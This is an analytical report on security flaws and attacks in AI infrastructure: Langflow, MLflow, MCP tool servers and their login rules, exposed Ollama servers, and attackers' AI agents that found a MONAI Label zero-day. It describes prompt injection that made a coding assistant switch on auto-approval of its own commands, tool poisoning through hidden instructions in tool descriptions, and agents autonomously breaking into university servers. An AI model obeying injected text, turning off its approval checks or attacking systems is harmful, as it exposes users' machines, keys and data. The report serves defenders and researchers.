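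Almost eight months passed between the publication of this flaw and the first known attack. VulnCheck knew of no public exploit for it when the attacks began, according to Security Affairs' *Hackers Target Langflow in CVE-2026-0768 Attacks*. The other two code-execution flaws had published exploits, and attacks followed within days. All three flaws were critical, which suggests that a public exploit affects the speed of attacks more than the severity score does, though three cases can't establish a rule.

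| Flaw | Function open to attack | Reported to developers | Fix | First attack seen | CISA's KEV catalog |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CVE-2025-3248 | Code check | February 22, 2025 | 1.3.0, March 31, 2025 | April 10, 2025 | May 5, 2025 |
| CVE-2026-33017 | Public workflows | February 25, 2026 | 1.9.0, April 14, 2026 | March 18, 2026 | March 25, 2026 |
| CVE-2026-5027 | File upload | January 2026 | 1.9.0, April 14, 2026 | May 20, 2026 | No entry by August 27, 2026 |
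| CVE-2026-0768 | Code check | July 18, 2025 | None confirmed by September 1, 2026 | August 29, 2026 | No entry by September 1, 2026 |

### Did the developers patch endpoints and leave the design alone?

Langflow can mostly check submitted code without running it. The 2025 fix required a login to use the check but did not change what the check did. IBM's *Security Bulletin* on a later flaw, CVE-2026-7873, shows that the check was still running parts of submitted code in version 1.10.0, more than a year after the login requirement was added. IBM then removed that step, so Langflow now only compiles the code, which translates it and finds errors in its form without running it. This fix contradicts Holm Security's statement that the only way to check the code is to run it.

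Zero Day Initiative (2026) reported a second flaw in the same endpoint on the same day as CVE-2026-0768. Its description matches that of CVE-2026-0770 in VulnCheck's list, a flaw attackers were exploiting by February 2026. Several CVE numbers therefore concern one function, and a change like IBM's, made in 2025, would probably have prevented most of these flaws.

The public chatbot flaw fits the pattern less well because its fix did change what the endpoint accepts. The flaw's finder criticized the failure to check which other endpoints led to `exec` after the 2025 flaw. The finder discovered the new flaw by comparing two similar functions in the same file, only one of which required a login. After any fix, developers can look for related flaws by starting at the dangerous call and listing every route to it.

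Some of the later flaws, such as path traversal, would have occurred in a well-designed workflow builder too, because they don't depend on running users' code. Path traversal does more harm, though, on a server full of keys. Before 2026, VulnCheck knew of one Langflow flaw that attackers had exploited, and by mid-August it had added 11 more. Part of this rise must also come from greater interest in Langflow, because not all of the flaws were new. One older flaw was CVE-2024-37014. In 2025, Sunkavally had considered it and three others questionable because they seemed to assume a server without authentication or an attacker with a password. The first assumption was realistic because auto-login was on by default.

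The design began to change in version 1.12.0, which added a sandbox for blocks that run code, but its use is optional. On October 28, IBM disclosed four more flaws, two of which scored 9.8 and were open to attackers without an account. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *Langflow* that the four flaws affect every version from 1.0.0 to 1.12.8 and that IBM offers no workaround. Operators who had moved to 1.12.0 in September had to upgrade again two months later, to version 1.13.0.

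One of the other two flaws involves model-written code in a workflow builder, Langflow. Its built-in assistant can create blocks, and a user with few permissions could get the assistant to write a block containing operating-system commands and submit it. Checking the user's login doesn't help much if the assistant can do things the user can't.

### Stored keys widen the damage

A workflow builder needs credentials for every service it connects, so one break-in can expose many systems. Sysdig says people commonly store keys for OpenAI, Anthropic and Amazon Web Services (AWS) in Langflow, along with database connections. The most determined attacker on Sysdig's decoys printed the environment variables, searched for database and settings files, and copied the secrets. Langflow was running there as an ordinary user, not as root, but this didn't protect the keys because Langflow needed to read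 them to work.

VPN Central's *Hackers Exploit Langflow Flaw to Steal AWS Keys and Build NATS-Based Botnet* reports that attackers who entered through CVE-2026-33017 used stolen AWS keys to explore the victim's cloud account, possibly to run language models at the victim's expense. Patching the server would not stop those attacks, so operators of an exposed server also have to replace its keys. Holm Security advises them to assume that attackers have already taken the keys.

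Two attackers who broke into VulnCheck's decoys put the same access to different uses. One came in through the upload flaw, installed remote-control software and then ran a credential-collecting program that finished in about 20 seconds. The other got in on April 22, 2026, through CVE-2025-3248, which was more than a year old by then. They started mining cryptocurrency in May, switched off the server's audit log in June, used a second Langflow flaw to install more software and finally searched for other targets.

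SecurityWeek's *Hackers Start Exploiting Critical Langflow Vulnerability* reports more than 15,000 successful attacks through three of the flaws. Reiter and colleagues counted these on VulnCheck's decoys, so the number measures attackers' activity, not the number of victims.

According to Sysdig, attackers target n8n as well as Langflow because tools that connect applications into automated workflows often have wide access to other services and companies deploy them without the usual security review.

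### When the server makes the request

*MLflow Vulnerability Exploited for Cloud Credential Theft* (Arghire, August 2026) reported attacks exploiting CVE-2026-64849, a critical server-side request forgery flaw in the experiment tracker MLflow. The flaw let attackers make the server send web requests to internal addresses and extract sensitive information. A firewall that keeps outsiders away from those addresses doesn't help, because the requests come from the server.

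On a rented cloud machine, one of those internal addresses may supply temporary credentials, which programs on the machine use to open storage or start other services without a stored password. An attacker who obtains them can do whatever the cloud account permits that machine to do. If that includes starting new machines or changing a program that another server runs, a flaw that only let the attacker fetch web pages can lead to code execution on other machines.

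The usual defence against request forgery is a list of permitted destinations. The server has to check the address it will actually contact, including after a redirect, because a harmless-looking web address can lead to an internal one. Some clouds also let operators require an extra token before a machine can get its credentials, and attackers can't supply that token through many request forgery flaws. The damage depends on the permissions the operator gave the machine. An experiment tracker may need access to only one storage folder, and an attacker who steals credentials limited to that folder can't use them to start a new server.

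## What risks do tool servers and coding assistants add?

The attacks on Langflow and MLflow began with a stranger's request to a server on the internet. A tool server can be attacked even if it accepts no outside connections, because its requests come from a language model whose input may include an attacker's text. Tool servers that do accept outside connections also need a login, and two scans from 2026 found many without one.

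### Hosts, clients and servers

Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in November 2024. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes its three roles. The host is the application a person uses, such as Claude Desktop or the code editor Cursor. A client inside the host communicates with servers. A server is a separate program that offers tools, data and ready-made prompts.

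In the sales example, the client first requests a list of tools from the server. The reply lists `sales_total`, with a description in plain English and the arguments it takes. The host gives this list to the model along with the manager's question. If the model chooses the tool, it writes the arguments, the client sends them, and the server runs the function and returns the result. MCP sets the format of this exchange. Sun, Kang and colleagues (2026) point out in *VIPER-MCP* that the protocol doesn't limit what a tool may do or ensure that the tool matches its description.

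MCP has two main ways of carrying the messages, called transports.

| | Local subprocess (stdio) | Network service (HTTP) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who starts the server | The host, on the user's own machine | An operator, often on a cloud platform |
| How messages travel | Through the program's standard input and output | As web requests |
| Who can connect | Only the host that started it | Anyone who can reach the address, unless the server checks |
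| What the server can reach | Normally whatever the user can | Whatever the operator allows |

Zhou and colleagues place a local server inside the same trust boundary as its host. This is reasonable for the connection, because outsiders can't open one. But the server should still treat the arguments it receives as untrusted, because they come from the model.

### From a tool argument to a system command

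Suppose a tool counts the lines in a sales report by calling `wc`, a standard Unix program. The model supplies the file name.

```python
# Vulnerable: a shell interprets the whole string
subprocess.run(f"wc -l {name}", shell=True)

# Fixed: the name is always a single argument
subprocess.run(["wc", "-l", "--", name])
```

The vulnerable line mishandles even a harmless file name like `north sales.csv`. It passes the string to a shell, the program that interprets typed commands. The shell splits the text at the space, so `wc` looks for two files, `north` and `sales.csv`. Some other characters end one command and start another, so an attacker could put them in a file name to add a command of their choosing.

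The fixed line runs `wc` without a shell. Python passes the name as one item in a list, and `wc` treats it as a file name whatever characters it contains. The `--` marks the end of the options, so `wc` won't read a name that begins with a hyphen as an option. This protection matters more for programs whose options can start other programs.

Passing arguments as a list doesn't help if the tool starts a program that is a shell. It also doesn't limit which file the name can refer to, so the tool still needs a defence against path traversal. For a task this small, the developer could also count the lines in Python without starting another program.

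Sun and colleagues found three common defences in MCP servers: passing arguments as a list, allowing only listed values, and checking that a path stays inside an authorised folder. They consider the first the strongest, because lists of permitted values fail if they are incomplete and path checks fail if the program changes the path afterwards.

One of the vulnerable servers belongs to bytebot, an agent that operates a desktop computer and has about 11,000 stars on GitHub. Its tool for writing files inserted the destination path into a shell command that ran with administrator rights. The tool's description did not indicate this. Bytebot runs the tool inside a container, so an attacker would control the container but not necessarily the host machine.

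### What a scan of 39,884 repositories found

Sun and colleagues built VIPER-MCP, a tool that looks for such flaws in two stages. It first reads a server's source code and traces each tool argument to functions that run commands, contact web addresses or open files. It then starts the server and gives an AI agent requests in ordinary language, revising them until the suspicious argument reaches the dangerous function. A flaw counted as confirmed only if the request had a visible effect.

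The agents sometimes interfered with the attacks. In one test, the model kept rewriting the malicious argument as a normal file name, and VIPER-MCP needed several rounds to get the malicious version through. An attacker can also make several attempts, so developers shouldn't rely on the model to sanitize arguments.

The researchers collected 47,647 public GitHub repositories and kept the 39,884 that contained servers in Python, TypeScript or JavaScript. In these they confirmed 106 previously unknown vulnerabilities, 67 of which had CVE numbers by the time of the study. That is about one for every 376 repositories, which is best read as a minimum because VIPER-MCP covers only command injection, server-side request forgery and path traversal. It doesn't check for missing logins, leaves out tools meant to run commands, and can't test a server that won't start without an outside service.

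Sun and colleagues also compared the scanner with two others on 130 servers with known flaws and 130 that two experts had judged free of them.

| Scanner | Vulnerable servers missed | Sound servers flagged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| VIPER-MCP | 10 (7.7%) | 0 |
| MCPSafetyScanner | 83 (63.8%) | 56 (43.1%) |
| Cisco's MCP Scanner | 95 (73.1%) | 32 (24.6%) |

The comparison favours VIPER-MCP, because 67 of the 130 vulnerable servers were its own discoveries. The ten it missed had kinds of flaw that it doesn't look for, such as SQL injection, so they must all be among the other 63, of which it missed about 16%. The other two scanners still did much worse, because their methods make it hard to find an unsafe call inside a function. Cisco's judged tools mainly from their descriptions and settings, and MCPSafetyScanner probed running servers without reading their code.

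### How the login rules changed

The first specification, Model Context Protocol (2024), left authentication out of the core standard and let clients and servers agree on their own methods. In March 2025, Model Context Protocol (2025) added rules for network servers, based on OAuth 2.1.

OAuth lets a person give an application limited access to an account without handing over the password. The person logs in on a web page run by a login server and approves the request. The login server then sends the browser back to the application with a one-time code, which the application exchanges for a token. The application attaches this token to its later requests.

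| Revision | Main change to the login rules |
| --- | --- |
| November 5, 2024 | No login rules in the core standard |
| March 26, 2025 | OAuth 2.1 for network servers that support authorization. Local servers take credentials from their environment |
| June 18, 2025 | The client must state which server a token is for, and that server must reject tokens issued for others |
| November 25, 2025 | Applications should preferably identify themselves through a document at a web address |
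| July 28, 2026 | The client must check which login server a reply came from, if the reply names one. Self-registration by applications is on its way out |

Authorization has remained optional in the Model Context Protocol. The March 2025 framework required OAuth 2.1 only for projects that chose to implement authorization, although Zhou and colleagues describe the framework as mandatory. The word "OPTIONAL" still appears in both Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2025), the November text, and its *Authorization* (2026). A network server with no login can therefore comply with the standard.

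Under the June 2025 rule in Model Context Protocol (2025), a server should accept only tokens issued for it. This matters to people who use several servers. If a payroll server doesn't check which server a token was issued for, anyone who breaks into a calendar server can try the tokens stored there on the payroll server.

The July 2026 check addresses cases where a client confuses two login servers and could send a code from the legitimate one to one run by an attacker. The client now records which login server it expects before it opens the browser, and compares this with the name in the reply before it sends the code anywhere. The protection has a gap because login servers are advised, but not required, to include their name. If a server omits its name and has never announced support for the feature, the client proceeds without the check. The maintainers expect to make the name mandatory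 in a later revision.

The July revision of the Model Context Protocol also requires each request to name the tool in a header, so a gateway can allow or block a call without reading the rest (Model Context Protocol, 2026, revision announcement). Servers reject requests whose header and body name different tools, according to the May post introducing the release candidate (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Otherwise, a caller could easily evade the gateway's check by putting a permitted tool in the header and a different one in the body.

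### Two measurements of missing logins

Zhou and colleagues used two search engines for internet-connected services to find 28,715 possible MCP servers. When they contacted the addresses, 7,973 responded as live servers. They checked 100 of these by hand and found one mistake.

Of the 7,973 servers, 3,233 (40.55%) let anyone use their tools without a login. Another 2,312 (29.00%) required a static key, which is a fixed secret that the client sends with its requests. The remaining 2,428 (30.45%) used OAuth.

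The researchers then looked at a random sample of the open servers. Most were tests or demonstrations and didn't appear to hold sensitive data. One was a company's internal customer database, from which anyone could retrieve more than 5,000 records with names, phone numbers and addresses. The study doesn't give the sample size, so it is hard to estimate how common such cases are. Even a demonstration server with no data can be worth attacking if one of its tools runs commands.

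*Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) reports a much higher figure. In four scans between July 15 and 24, 2026, Padilla searched package registries and MCP directories as well as search engines, and confirmed 640 different servers. Padilla's software audited 414 of them by calling their tools, and 380 (91.8%) lacked OAuth.

The 40.55% and 91.8% figures are consistent because the first covers servers without any authentication, while Padilla's covers servers without OAuth. A server that uses a static key has authentication but not OAuth, so it counts only toward the 91.8%. The table compares the two studies on each definition.

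| | Zhou and colleagues | Padilla |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No login of any kind | 40.55% of 7,973 | 22.8% of 464 (July 21 scan only) |
| No OAuth | 69.5% of 7,973 | 91.8% of 414 |

Padilla's sample has fewer servers without any login but more without OAuth, so differences in the samples must matter too. One cause is probably that the audit counted an address only if it accepted an opening message, and left out servers that replied with a login error. A server that follows MCP's OAuth rules rejects requests without a token, so the audit probably missed many of the better-protected servers. The 91.8% is therefore a poor estimate for remote MCP servers in general. In the discussion, Padilla also calls it the rate of "unauthenticated" servers, which is wrong by the study's own definitions.

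A static key can be adequate for a server with one user, but Padilla often found keys that were predictable or empty, which provide almost no protection.

Later scans may be hard to compare with either study because both identified servers through an opening handshake that the protocol's July 2026 revision removed (Model Context Protocol, *Key Changes*, 2026).

### How many servers offer a shell to strangers?

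Padilla counted 687 "tool instances" that advertised the ability to run shell commands without a login. The number of servers may be lower, because one server can offer many tools. The count also rests largely on names and descriptions, and a tool that advertises a shell may run commands only inside a sandbox.

The number of servers is probably much smaller. Padilla describes the servers rated critical as those with unauthenticated shell execution, and the last three scans found 17, 41 and 35 of them. The 41 were about 9% of the servers confirmed in that scan. Strangers may still be able to run commands on dozens of machines, which is serious, but the "hundreds" in the conclusion of *Exposed by Design* seems to be a count of tools mistaken for a count of servers.

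Of the 464 servers confirmed on July 21, 193 (41.6%) were offline three days later, including only nine of the 41 critical ones. Padilla suggests that the most dangerous servers last longer because people use them for real work. That may be true, but 41 servers over a single three-day period are limited evidence.

The audit led to 68 vulnerability reports. One concerned a document-processing server with a tool that fetched any web address, including the internal one that supplies cloud credentials. Attackers used the same route against MLflow. Padilla inferred the flaw from a reply that took 11.9 seconds instead of 0.3, and he didn't retrieve any credentials, so the evidence is indirect. The developers fixed the flaw by limiting the tool to approved sites.

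### Flaws in servers that do use OAuth

Zhou and colleagues also tested how well servers implemented OAuth. They started with 1,118 servers that let applications register themselves, and had 119 left after removing duplicates and servers they couldn't test. All 119 had at least one flaw, and together they had 325.

Registration flaws affected 96.6% of them. When an application registers, it must give the login server a return address for the one-time code. Some login servers accepted any address from anyone. An attacker could register an application with their own address and send a victim the login link. If the victim approved, the code went to the attacker, who could use it to get into the victim's account.

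The victim has to approve, so a login page that clearly shows where the authorization code is going gives people a chance to refuse. Some servers didn't show this, which is one of a second group of flaws that affected 85.7% of the servers. The group also includes weak enforcement of PKCE, a check that ties each code to the application that asked for it. The application creates a secret for each login and at first sends only a value derived from it. It must send the secret itself when it exchanges the code, so someone who intercepts the code can't use it.

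The finding that every server had a flaw doesn't extend to OAuth servers in general. The researchers chose servers with self-registration, the feature in which most of the flaws occurred, and dropped 316 because strict company access controls kept the team out. Accepting unknown clients is also close to the purpose of self-registration, which the March 2025 rules recommended so that any client could connect to any server.

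MCP's maintainers have since deprecated the feature, though it will keep working for at least a year. In its replacement, the login server reads the permitted return addresses from a document at the application's own web address. An attacker can still publish such a document for a new application, but can't easily pose as a well-known one.

These flaws expose accounts but don't run code by themselves. The damage depends on which tools the account can use. If one of those tools can run commands, an attacker may need only a stolen token to run code.

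### When the server attacks the client

The login process has also exposed users to malicious servers. Some hosts could only start local servers, so their users installed mcp-remote, a small program that the host launches as a subprocess to relay messages to a network server. If the server requires a login, mcp-remote gets the login page's address from the server and opens it in the user's browser.

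A flaw in mcp-remote, a program that connects AI applications to remote tool servers, let a malicious server run a command on the user's machine by replying with a crafted address. The security company JFrog disclosed the flaw, CVE-2025-6514, in July 2025, with a severity of 9.6 out of 10. The attacker had full control over the command on Windows and more limited control on macOS and Linux. The flaw affected versions 0.0.5 to 0.1.15 and was fixed in 0.1.16.

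The mistake is the same as in the line-counting tool, except that the text comes from the server and the command runs on the client. A client should accept only ordinary web addresses from a server and shouldn't pass them through a shell.

A malicious server can also target the model by hiding instructions in its tool descriptions, which go into the prompt. Researchers call this tool poisoning. Padilla's software flagged 47 of the 414 audited servers for it, but a flag is not a confirmed attack, and Padilla treats these counts as estimates. A server can also show harmless descriptions at first and change them after the user approves the tools.

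### How a repository can take over a coding assistant

A coding assistant can read and edit a project's files and run commands, for example to test a program. Anything it reads can enter the prompt, including a comment in the code, the installation instructions or a stranger's bug report. A prompt injection in that text can lead the assistant to run an attacker's command, even if the software has no coding error.

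The usual protection is to ask the user before a command runs. This works only if the assistant can't turn off the prompt, but some assistants keep their settings in the project folder, where they are allowed to edit files.

The security researcher Johann Rehberger showed that injected text could make GitHub Copilot run commands without asking the user in Microsoft's editor Visual Studio Code (CVE-2025-53773). The text could make the assistant edit the project's settings file and turn on an option that approved all its actions automatically. Microsoft patched the flaw in August 2025, and the editor now asks for confirmation before the assistant changes sensitive files such as settings files.

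A flaw in Cursor, CVE-2025-54136, let an attacker run commands on another user's machine without prompt injection. A Cursor project can include a file that lists MCP servers, and the entry for a local server contains the command that starts it. Cursor required the user's approval for a new entry but not for later changes to its command. Someone with write access to a shared repository could add a harmless entry, wait for a colleague to approve it and then replace the command. Cursor would run the new command when the colleague next opened the project. Since version 1.3, released in July 2025, Cursor has required new approval after any change to an entry.

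A model that resists prompt injection better would have made the Copilot attack harder, but it would not have affected the Cursor attack, because the editor ran the command itself. Teams that share repositories should review changes to assistant settings and MCP server lists as carefully as changes to program code. A developer's machine often holds keys to source code and cloud accounts, and one edited line in a settings file or server list can expose them.

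## How many AI servers are exposed, and how fast are their flaws exploited?

A server on the public internet is easier to attack than a user of a shared repository, because anyone can send the server a request, while the repository attack works only if somebody opens the project. Censys, a company that scans the internet, found 267,915 addresses with AI-related software in July 2026, up 63% from 164,088 in October 2025. The count covers 44 products (Pogorelec, 2026, *The internet’s attack surface moves at very different speeds*). One of them, the workflow builder n8n, accounts for 113,926 addresses, or 43% of the total.

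Some smaller products grew faster. Censys (2026) reports that Langflow's internet presence grew by 169% in the nine months and LiteLLM's by 97%. OpenClaw, the personal AI agent, first shipped with a control panel on January 5, 2026. Censys found two exposed panels six days later and 85,478 on April 7. The number seems to have dropped since. *Companies are building with AI — and exposing new security risks* (Sabin, 2026) puts it at just over 54,000.

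Censys also estimated how many n8n servers run a version with a critical flaw. It could read the version on 89% of them, and 76% of those had at least one flaw with a severity of 9.0 or more:

- 113,926 × 0.89 ≈ 101,400 servers with a readable version
- 101,400 × 0.76 ≈ 77,000 servers with an affected version

*Three In Four Exposed n8n Servers* (Hinton, 2026) reports that 76,991 exposed n8n servers run affected versions, or 68% of all exposed n8n servers. If every server with an unreadable version were also affected, the share would be 79%, so the true share is probably between the two.

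Censys counted only flaws disclosed between December 2025 and May 2026. A few of these flaws apply only with particular settings, but excluding them lowers the result only from 76.1% to 75.9%. The median server was 103 releases, or about four months, behind the newest version.

### Exposed, vulnerable and compromised

A server is exposed if strangers can reach it, vulnerable if it has a flaw that an attacker could exploit in its actual setup, and compromised if somebody has already got in. Each claim needs its own evidence, though news reports often treat the three as degrees of the same thing.

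Many of the servers at the 267,915 exposed addresses may require a login, and Censys notes that exposure doesn't prove a system is vulnerable or compromised.

Version matching suggests that the 76,991 n8n servers are vulnerable, but doesn't prove it. As in the study of 63,243 live services, an operator may have switched off the affected feature. A flaw can also score above 9 even if the attacker needs an account, and n8n's login would keep strangers from exploiting it. For many operators that login is the only barrier, because 67% of the exposed servers had no protective proxy in front of n8n.

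Neither number measures how many servers attackers have entered. A server can also be compromised without a software flaw, because even a fully patched one will run a malicious add-on. In January 2026, attackers published malicious n8n add-ons that looked like ordinary integrations, and Censys found that at least eight of them collected credentials.

*The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem* (Paganini, 2026) reports that the company Mysterium VPN found 36,769 exposed AI endpoints, only 2% of which had an HTTP authentication gate. This gate is a check that the web server makes before it delivers anything. The other 98% were not necessarily open to everyone, because many products have their own login page instead, which a test for an HTTP gate may miss.

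### Why counts of Ollama servers differ so much

By default, Ollama accepts connections only from the machine it runs on. If an internet scan finds an Ollama server, somebody has made it reachable, perhaps without realising it. Estimates of the number of exposed servers range from 7,675 to 175,108.

The higher number comes from *Silent Brothers*, a joint study by Censys and SentinelLABS, the research team of the security company SentinelOne. They scanned for 293 days in 2025 and counted every address where they saw Ollama at least once. The lower number comes from the security company Rapid7, which scanned on a single day, November 10, 2026.

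The total from a long scan includes servers that were never online at the same time, and it can count one machine many times. A laptop on a home connection that gets a new address every week would appear as about 42 hosts over 293 days. SentinelLABS saw 36% of its hosts only once. Another 13%, or about 23,000 hosts, appeared more than 100 times each and produced 76% of the data.

The study's scanners probably detected no more than roughly 25,000 hosts on a typical day, judging by its figures. The researchers recorded 7.23 million observations, or about 24,700 a day. The 23,000 persistent hosts average about 240 observations each, so the scanners seem to have recorded a host roughly once a day while it was online.

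This explains most of the gap, but Rapid7's count is still only about a third of that estimate. The two teams may have defined an open server differently, and their scans were almost a year apart. The lower count doesn't show that most owners have since closed their servers.

The daily estimates are the better measure of how many targets an attacker has today. The 175,108 figure is closer to the number of people who have exposed Ollama at some point, though it is too high because addresses change.

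### Hobby machines and decoys

Many of the exposed Ollama servers are probably in people's homes. SentinelLABS found 56% of the hosts on fixed-line telecom networks, which include home internet providers. When the researchers grouped the same hosts differently, 32% were on telecom and residential networks and 32% were with the largest cloud companies. They couldn't identify the network type for 16% to 19% of the hosts.

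Home machines tended to have more models installed but were less often running one at the time of the scan. Most of them would be of little interest to an attacker looking for company documents. Attackers who want free computing power would prefer the roughly 5,000 hosts that had advanced capabilities and an average uptime of 87%.

SentinelLABS also warns that 48% of the hosts advertise tool calling, which it rates as the most severe risk in its data. The warning may be too strong. Advertising tool calling shows that a model on the server can write a request for a tool, but the application using the model carries out the request. An Ollama server without such an application cannot run the tool.

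Decoy servers also distort the counts, because a good decoy looks like a real server to anyone who scans the internet. Censys may have removed some from its data. Its early figures were about 183,000 addresses for October 2025 and 294,000 for July 2026, and its final figures are roughly a tenth lower. In August it had made a similar correction to its count of industrial control systems, excluding hosts that were probably not real devices. The revision barely changed the growth rate between October and July, from 61% to 63%, so that rate is more reliable than either total.

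### What strangers left on Ollama servers

Ollama's interface has no built-in login, so anyone who can reach it can list, run, copy or add models. Any model a stranger adds appears in the server's list, so Rapid7 checked these lists for signs that outsiders had used the servers. It found suspicious entries on 4,209 of the 7,675 servers (54.8%), according to Cornelißen (2026), in *Offene Ollama-Server tragen oft fremde Spuren*.

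| Entry in the model list | Servers |
| --- | --- |
| Markers, some with the server's own address in the name | 3,091 |
| Models loaded from a bare IP address | 1,817 |
| Models from free tunnels or throwaway registries | 1,721 |
| Names of well-known commercial models, probably small models under a false name | 1,190 |
| Encoded file paths, for example to password files | 55 |

The rows add up to 7,874, so many servers had more than one kind of entry. Automated tools probably left the markers. When a server loads a model from an outsider's address, the outsider learns that the server accepts commands and can connect to the internet. Some markers from June were still there in November, which suggests that the owners rarely check the list.

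An entry of this kind is good evidence that a stranger gave the server a command, but not that the stranger ran code on the machine. Even on the 55 servers with file paths, the entries show only what the attackers were after. The method resembles an attack on CVE-2024-37032, an old Ollama flaw fixed in version 0.1.34, but Rapid7 doesn't know which versions the servers were running.

The 54.8% could be too high, because some entries may have come from researchers or from owners with odd naming habits. It could also be too low, because a stranger who only runs the models already on a server adds nothing to the list, and an intruder can delete an entry afterwards.

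Strangers can also cost the owner money without exploiting any flaw. 79% of the servers listed at least one model that runs in Ollama's cloud. If the owner had signed in to Ollama, others could use that account through the open server. Rapid7 didn't send any requests to the models, so it couldn't tell how many owners had signed in.

### AI products in the KEV catalog

CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalog is stronger evidence of attacks than a scan. The table shows its entries for AI software and tools that AI applications are commonly built on.

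| Added | Product | Flaw |
| --- | --- | --- |
| May 5, 2025 | Langflow | CVE-2025-3248, code check without a login |
| March 25, 2026 | Langflow | CVE-2026-33017, public workflows that accept code |
| May 21, 2026 | Langflow | CVE-2025-34291, requests from other websites |
| By summer 2026 | LiteLLM | CVE-2026-42208, SQL injection without a login |
| August 4, 2026 | Langflow | CVE-2026-9198, auto-login combined with the code check |
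| Early September 2026 | LiteLLM, Kestra, Starlette | Part of a batch of seven flaws |
| November 23, 2026 | MONAI Label | CVE-2026-133968, path traversal in uploads |

eSecurity Planet's *CISA Adds 7 Exploited Flaws as Attackers Target AI Infrastructure* (2026) describes the September batch. Kestra runs automated workflows, and Starlette is a general Python toolkit for building web services. Many AI servers use Starlette, but so does a lot of other software, and the batch also included a flaw in SonicWall's security products. CISA has no separate category for AI, so the length of any list of AI flaws depends on which software its compiler counts as AI.

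The dates in the table show when CISA acted. For CVE-2025-34291, that was months after VulnCheck had recorded attacks, so a team that waits for a KEV entry before patching will sometimes be months late.

### How AI agents found a flaw in MONAI Label

The most recent entry in the table, a flaw in MONAI Label, is unusual because attackers' AI agents found it themselves. MONAI Label is an open-source server that research teams use to label medical scans and train imaging models. The flaw was a zero-day, meaning the server's developers didn't know about it when the attack took place.

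Amazon's security team could follow the attack closely because the attackers had left their own server open. *Hackers’ AI agents found a zero-day in 11 minutes, Amazon says* (Constantin, 2026) reports that on September 10, 2026, the team found the attackers' control panel on the internet without a login, along with the full history of prompts and output. The panel belonged to Cairn, an open-source framework in which several AI agents work together on penetration testing, hacking that companies pay for to test their own defences.

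The operator gave the agents a list of addresses at universities in East Asia and the goal "obtain shell access", meaning the ability to run commands on a machine. The agents chose the methods. The campaign began on September 8 and lasted about 48 hours.

Most of the attacks failed. At one university, the agents took 148 steps over 16 hours to attack a Redis database, without success. At another, they tried more than 30,000 username and password combinations on a GPU server for over six hours and also failed, according to Greig (2026), in *Amazon says Chinese hackers used Cairn AI tool to discover apparent zero-day*.

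The attack on MONAI Label went through these steps:

1. The agents mapped the server's interface and found its upload function, which required no login.
2. They tested whether one of the upload fields was open to path traversal. It was, because MONAI Label added the caller's file identifier to the path of its storage folder and didn't check that the result was still inside the folder.
3. They wrote files to the server about 11 minutes after they had started mapping it.
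4. In a later session, they used the same flaw to place a file that Python runs whenever it starts. They then used a training feature to start a new Python process, which ran the file and gave them a connection as root.

The 11 minutes cover only finding the flaw and writing files, according to The Hacker News' *Attackers' AI Agents Found a Zero-Day in Medical-Imaging Software* (2026). Headlines about the case tend to include the takeover in that time. The agents got root access because of how that one server was set up. Where MONAI Label runs under an account with few permissions, the same flaw gives an attacker less access.

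The operator gave the agents a tunnel into a second university's network, where the same software was running. Greig reports that this university was breached through the same flaw, but The Hacker News writes that Amazon believes this and hasn't confirmed it. Amazon links the operator to China with moderate confidence, based on prompts in Simplified Chinese, the time zone setting and the choice of targets. It hasn't named a group or established that a government was involved.

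The flaw was a simple path traversal, one of the most common errors in AI software, and an experienced human tester might have found it in an afternoon. The agents failed against the server where they had to guess a password. They did reduce the effort needed to look for flaws. Few attackers would have spent an afternoon studying MONAI Label, a specialised product whose newest release dates from 2024. If agents can examine whatever software they come across, operators of little-known products can no longer expect attackers to overlook them.

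The fix took much longer than the attack. The developers merged a correction into the public source code on October 19 but had still not released a fixed version on November 21. For at least a month, anyone who read the change could have learned about the flaw while ordinary users had nothing to upgrade to.

### Other attacks that used AI agents

On November 17, 2026, three days before Amazon's report on Cairn, Google's researchers described its use in intrusions at US aerospace companies. Like Amazon, they found that it could work from a target's address to the operator's goal. They also discussed similar frameworks, including Artex, CyberStrikeAI and PentAGI. Greig mentions an earlier study by the company Gambit Security, which found that a criminal group had used Cairn to break into online retailers.

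Most of these victims were not attacked through AI software, so the reports are better evidence of attackers' tools than of flaws in LLM products. But some attackers do aim their agents at AI servers. *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims' expense* (Markovic, 2026) describes an agent that takes over exposed models and uses them to steal credentials and mine cryptocurrency. An exposed model server gives such an agent a target and free computing power for its next attack.

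None of these reports gives a rate. Investigators write about the attacks they discover, and Amazon discovered this one because the operator forgot to set a password. More careful attackers may be using the same tools unnoticed. The publicity may also make a still rare kind of attack look common.

### What decoy servers record

Decoys give a better idea of the traffic an ordinary exposed server receives. Vectoral, a fraud detection company, put 14 of them on the internet in late October 2026, imitating LiteLLM, vLLM and Ollama servers accidentally left open. *What we learned running an LLM Honeypot network* (Lenhard, 2026) reports that they received 426,832 requests from 11,312 addresses over four weeks, or about 1,100 requests per decoy per day.

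The first malicious request came within five hours. Within a week, between 700 and 1,000 addresses were contacting the decoys each day. Roughly three-quarters of all requests only gathered information, such as the list of models or the software version. About 680 addresses, or 6%, asked a model to generate text.

This fits what Rapid7 found on real servers, where the most common traces were markers rather than signs of a break-in. Most visitors seem to be compiling lists of usable servers, for themselves or for sale, so the number of requests is a poor measure of danger. But an attacker who already has such a list, with version numbers, doesn't need to search for targets when a new flaw becomes public. This may partly explain why attacks on Langflow's public workflows began about 20 hours after the advisory.

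The five-hour figure applies to a decoy server that anyone could use for free without logging in. Decoys of this type can't show how quickly attackers would exploit a newly published flaw in a server that requires a login.

### How many flaws do attackers exploit?

VulnCheck found that attackers exploit about 1.4% of recorded flaws. Researchers disclosed more than 80 flaws in n8n within about nine months. If n8n were typical, attackers would exploit about one of them.

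Censys counted 18 CVEs for Langflow between 2024 and 2026, and four of them (22%) were in the KEV catalog. That is about 16 times VulnCheck's average of 1.4%. Eighteen flaws are a small sample, and Langflow stands out partly because attackers have targeted it so often, so the 22% shouldn't be applied to AI software in general. Still, the 1.4% average is a bad guide to a server that runs code by design, holds provider keys and is open to the internet. The average includes a great many flaws that are in rarely used programs or that an attacker can exploit only after getting into the machine some other way.

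The 1.4% is also a minimum, because VulnCheck can count only exploitation that somebody has noticed. Some recent flaws will join the list later, as Langflow's CVE-2026-0768 did after almost eight months.

### What this means for patching deadlines

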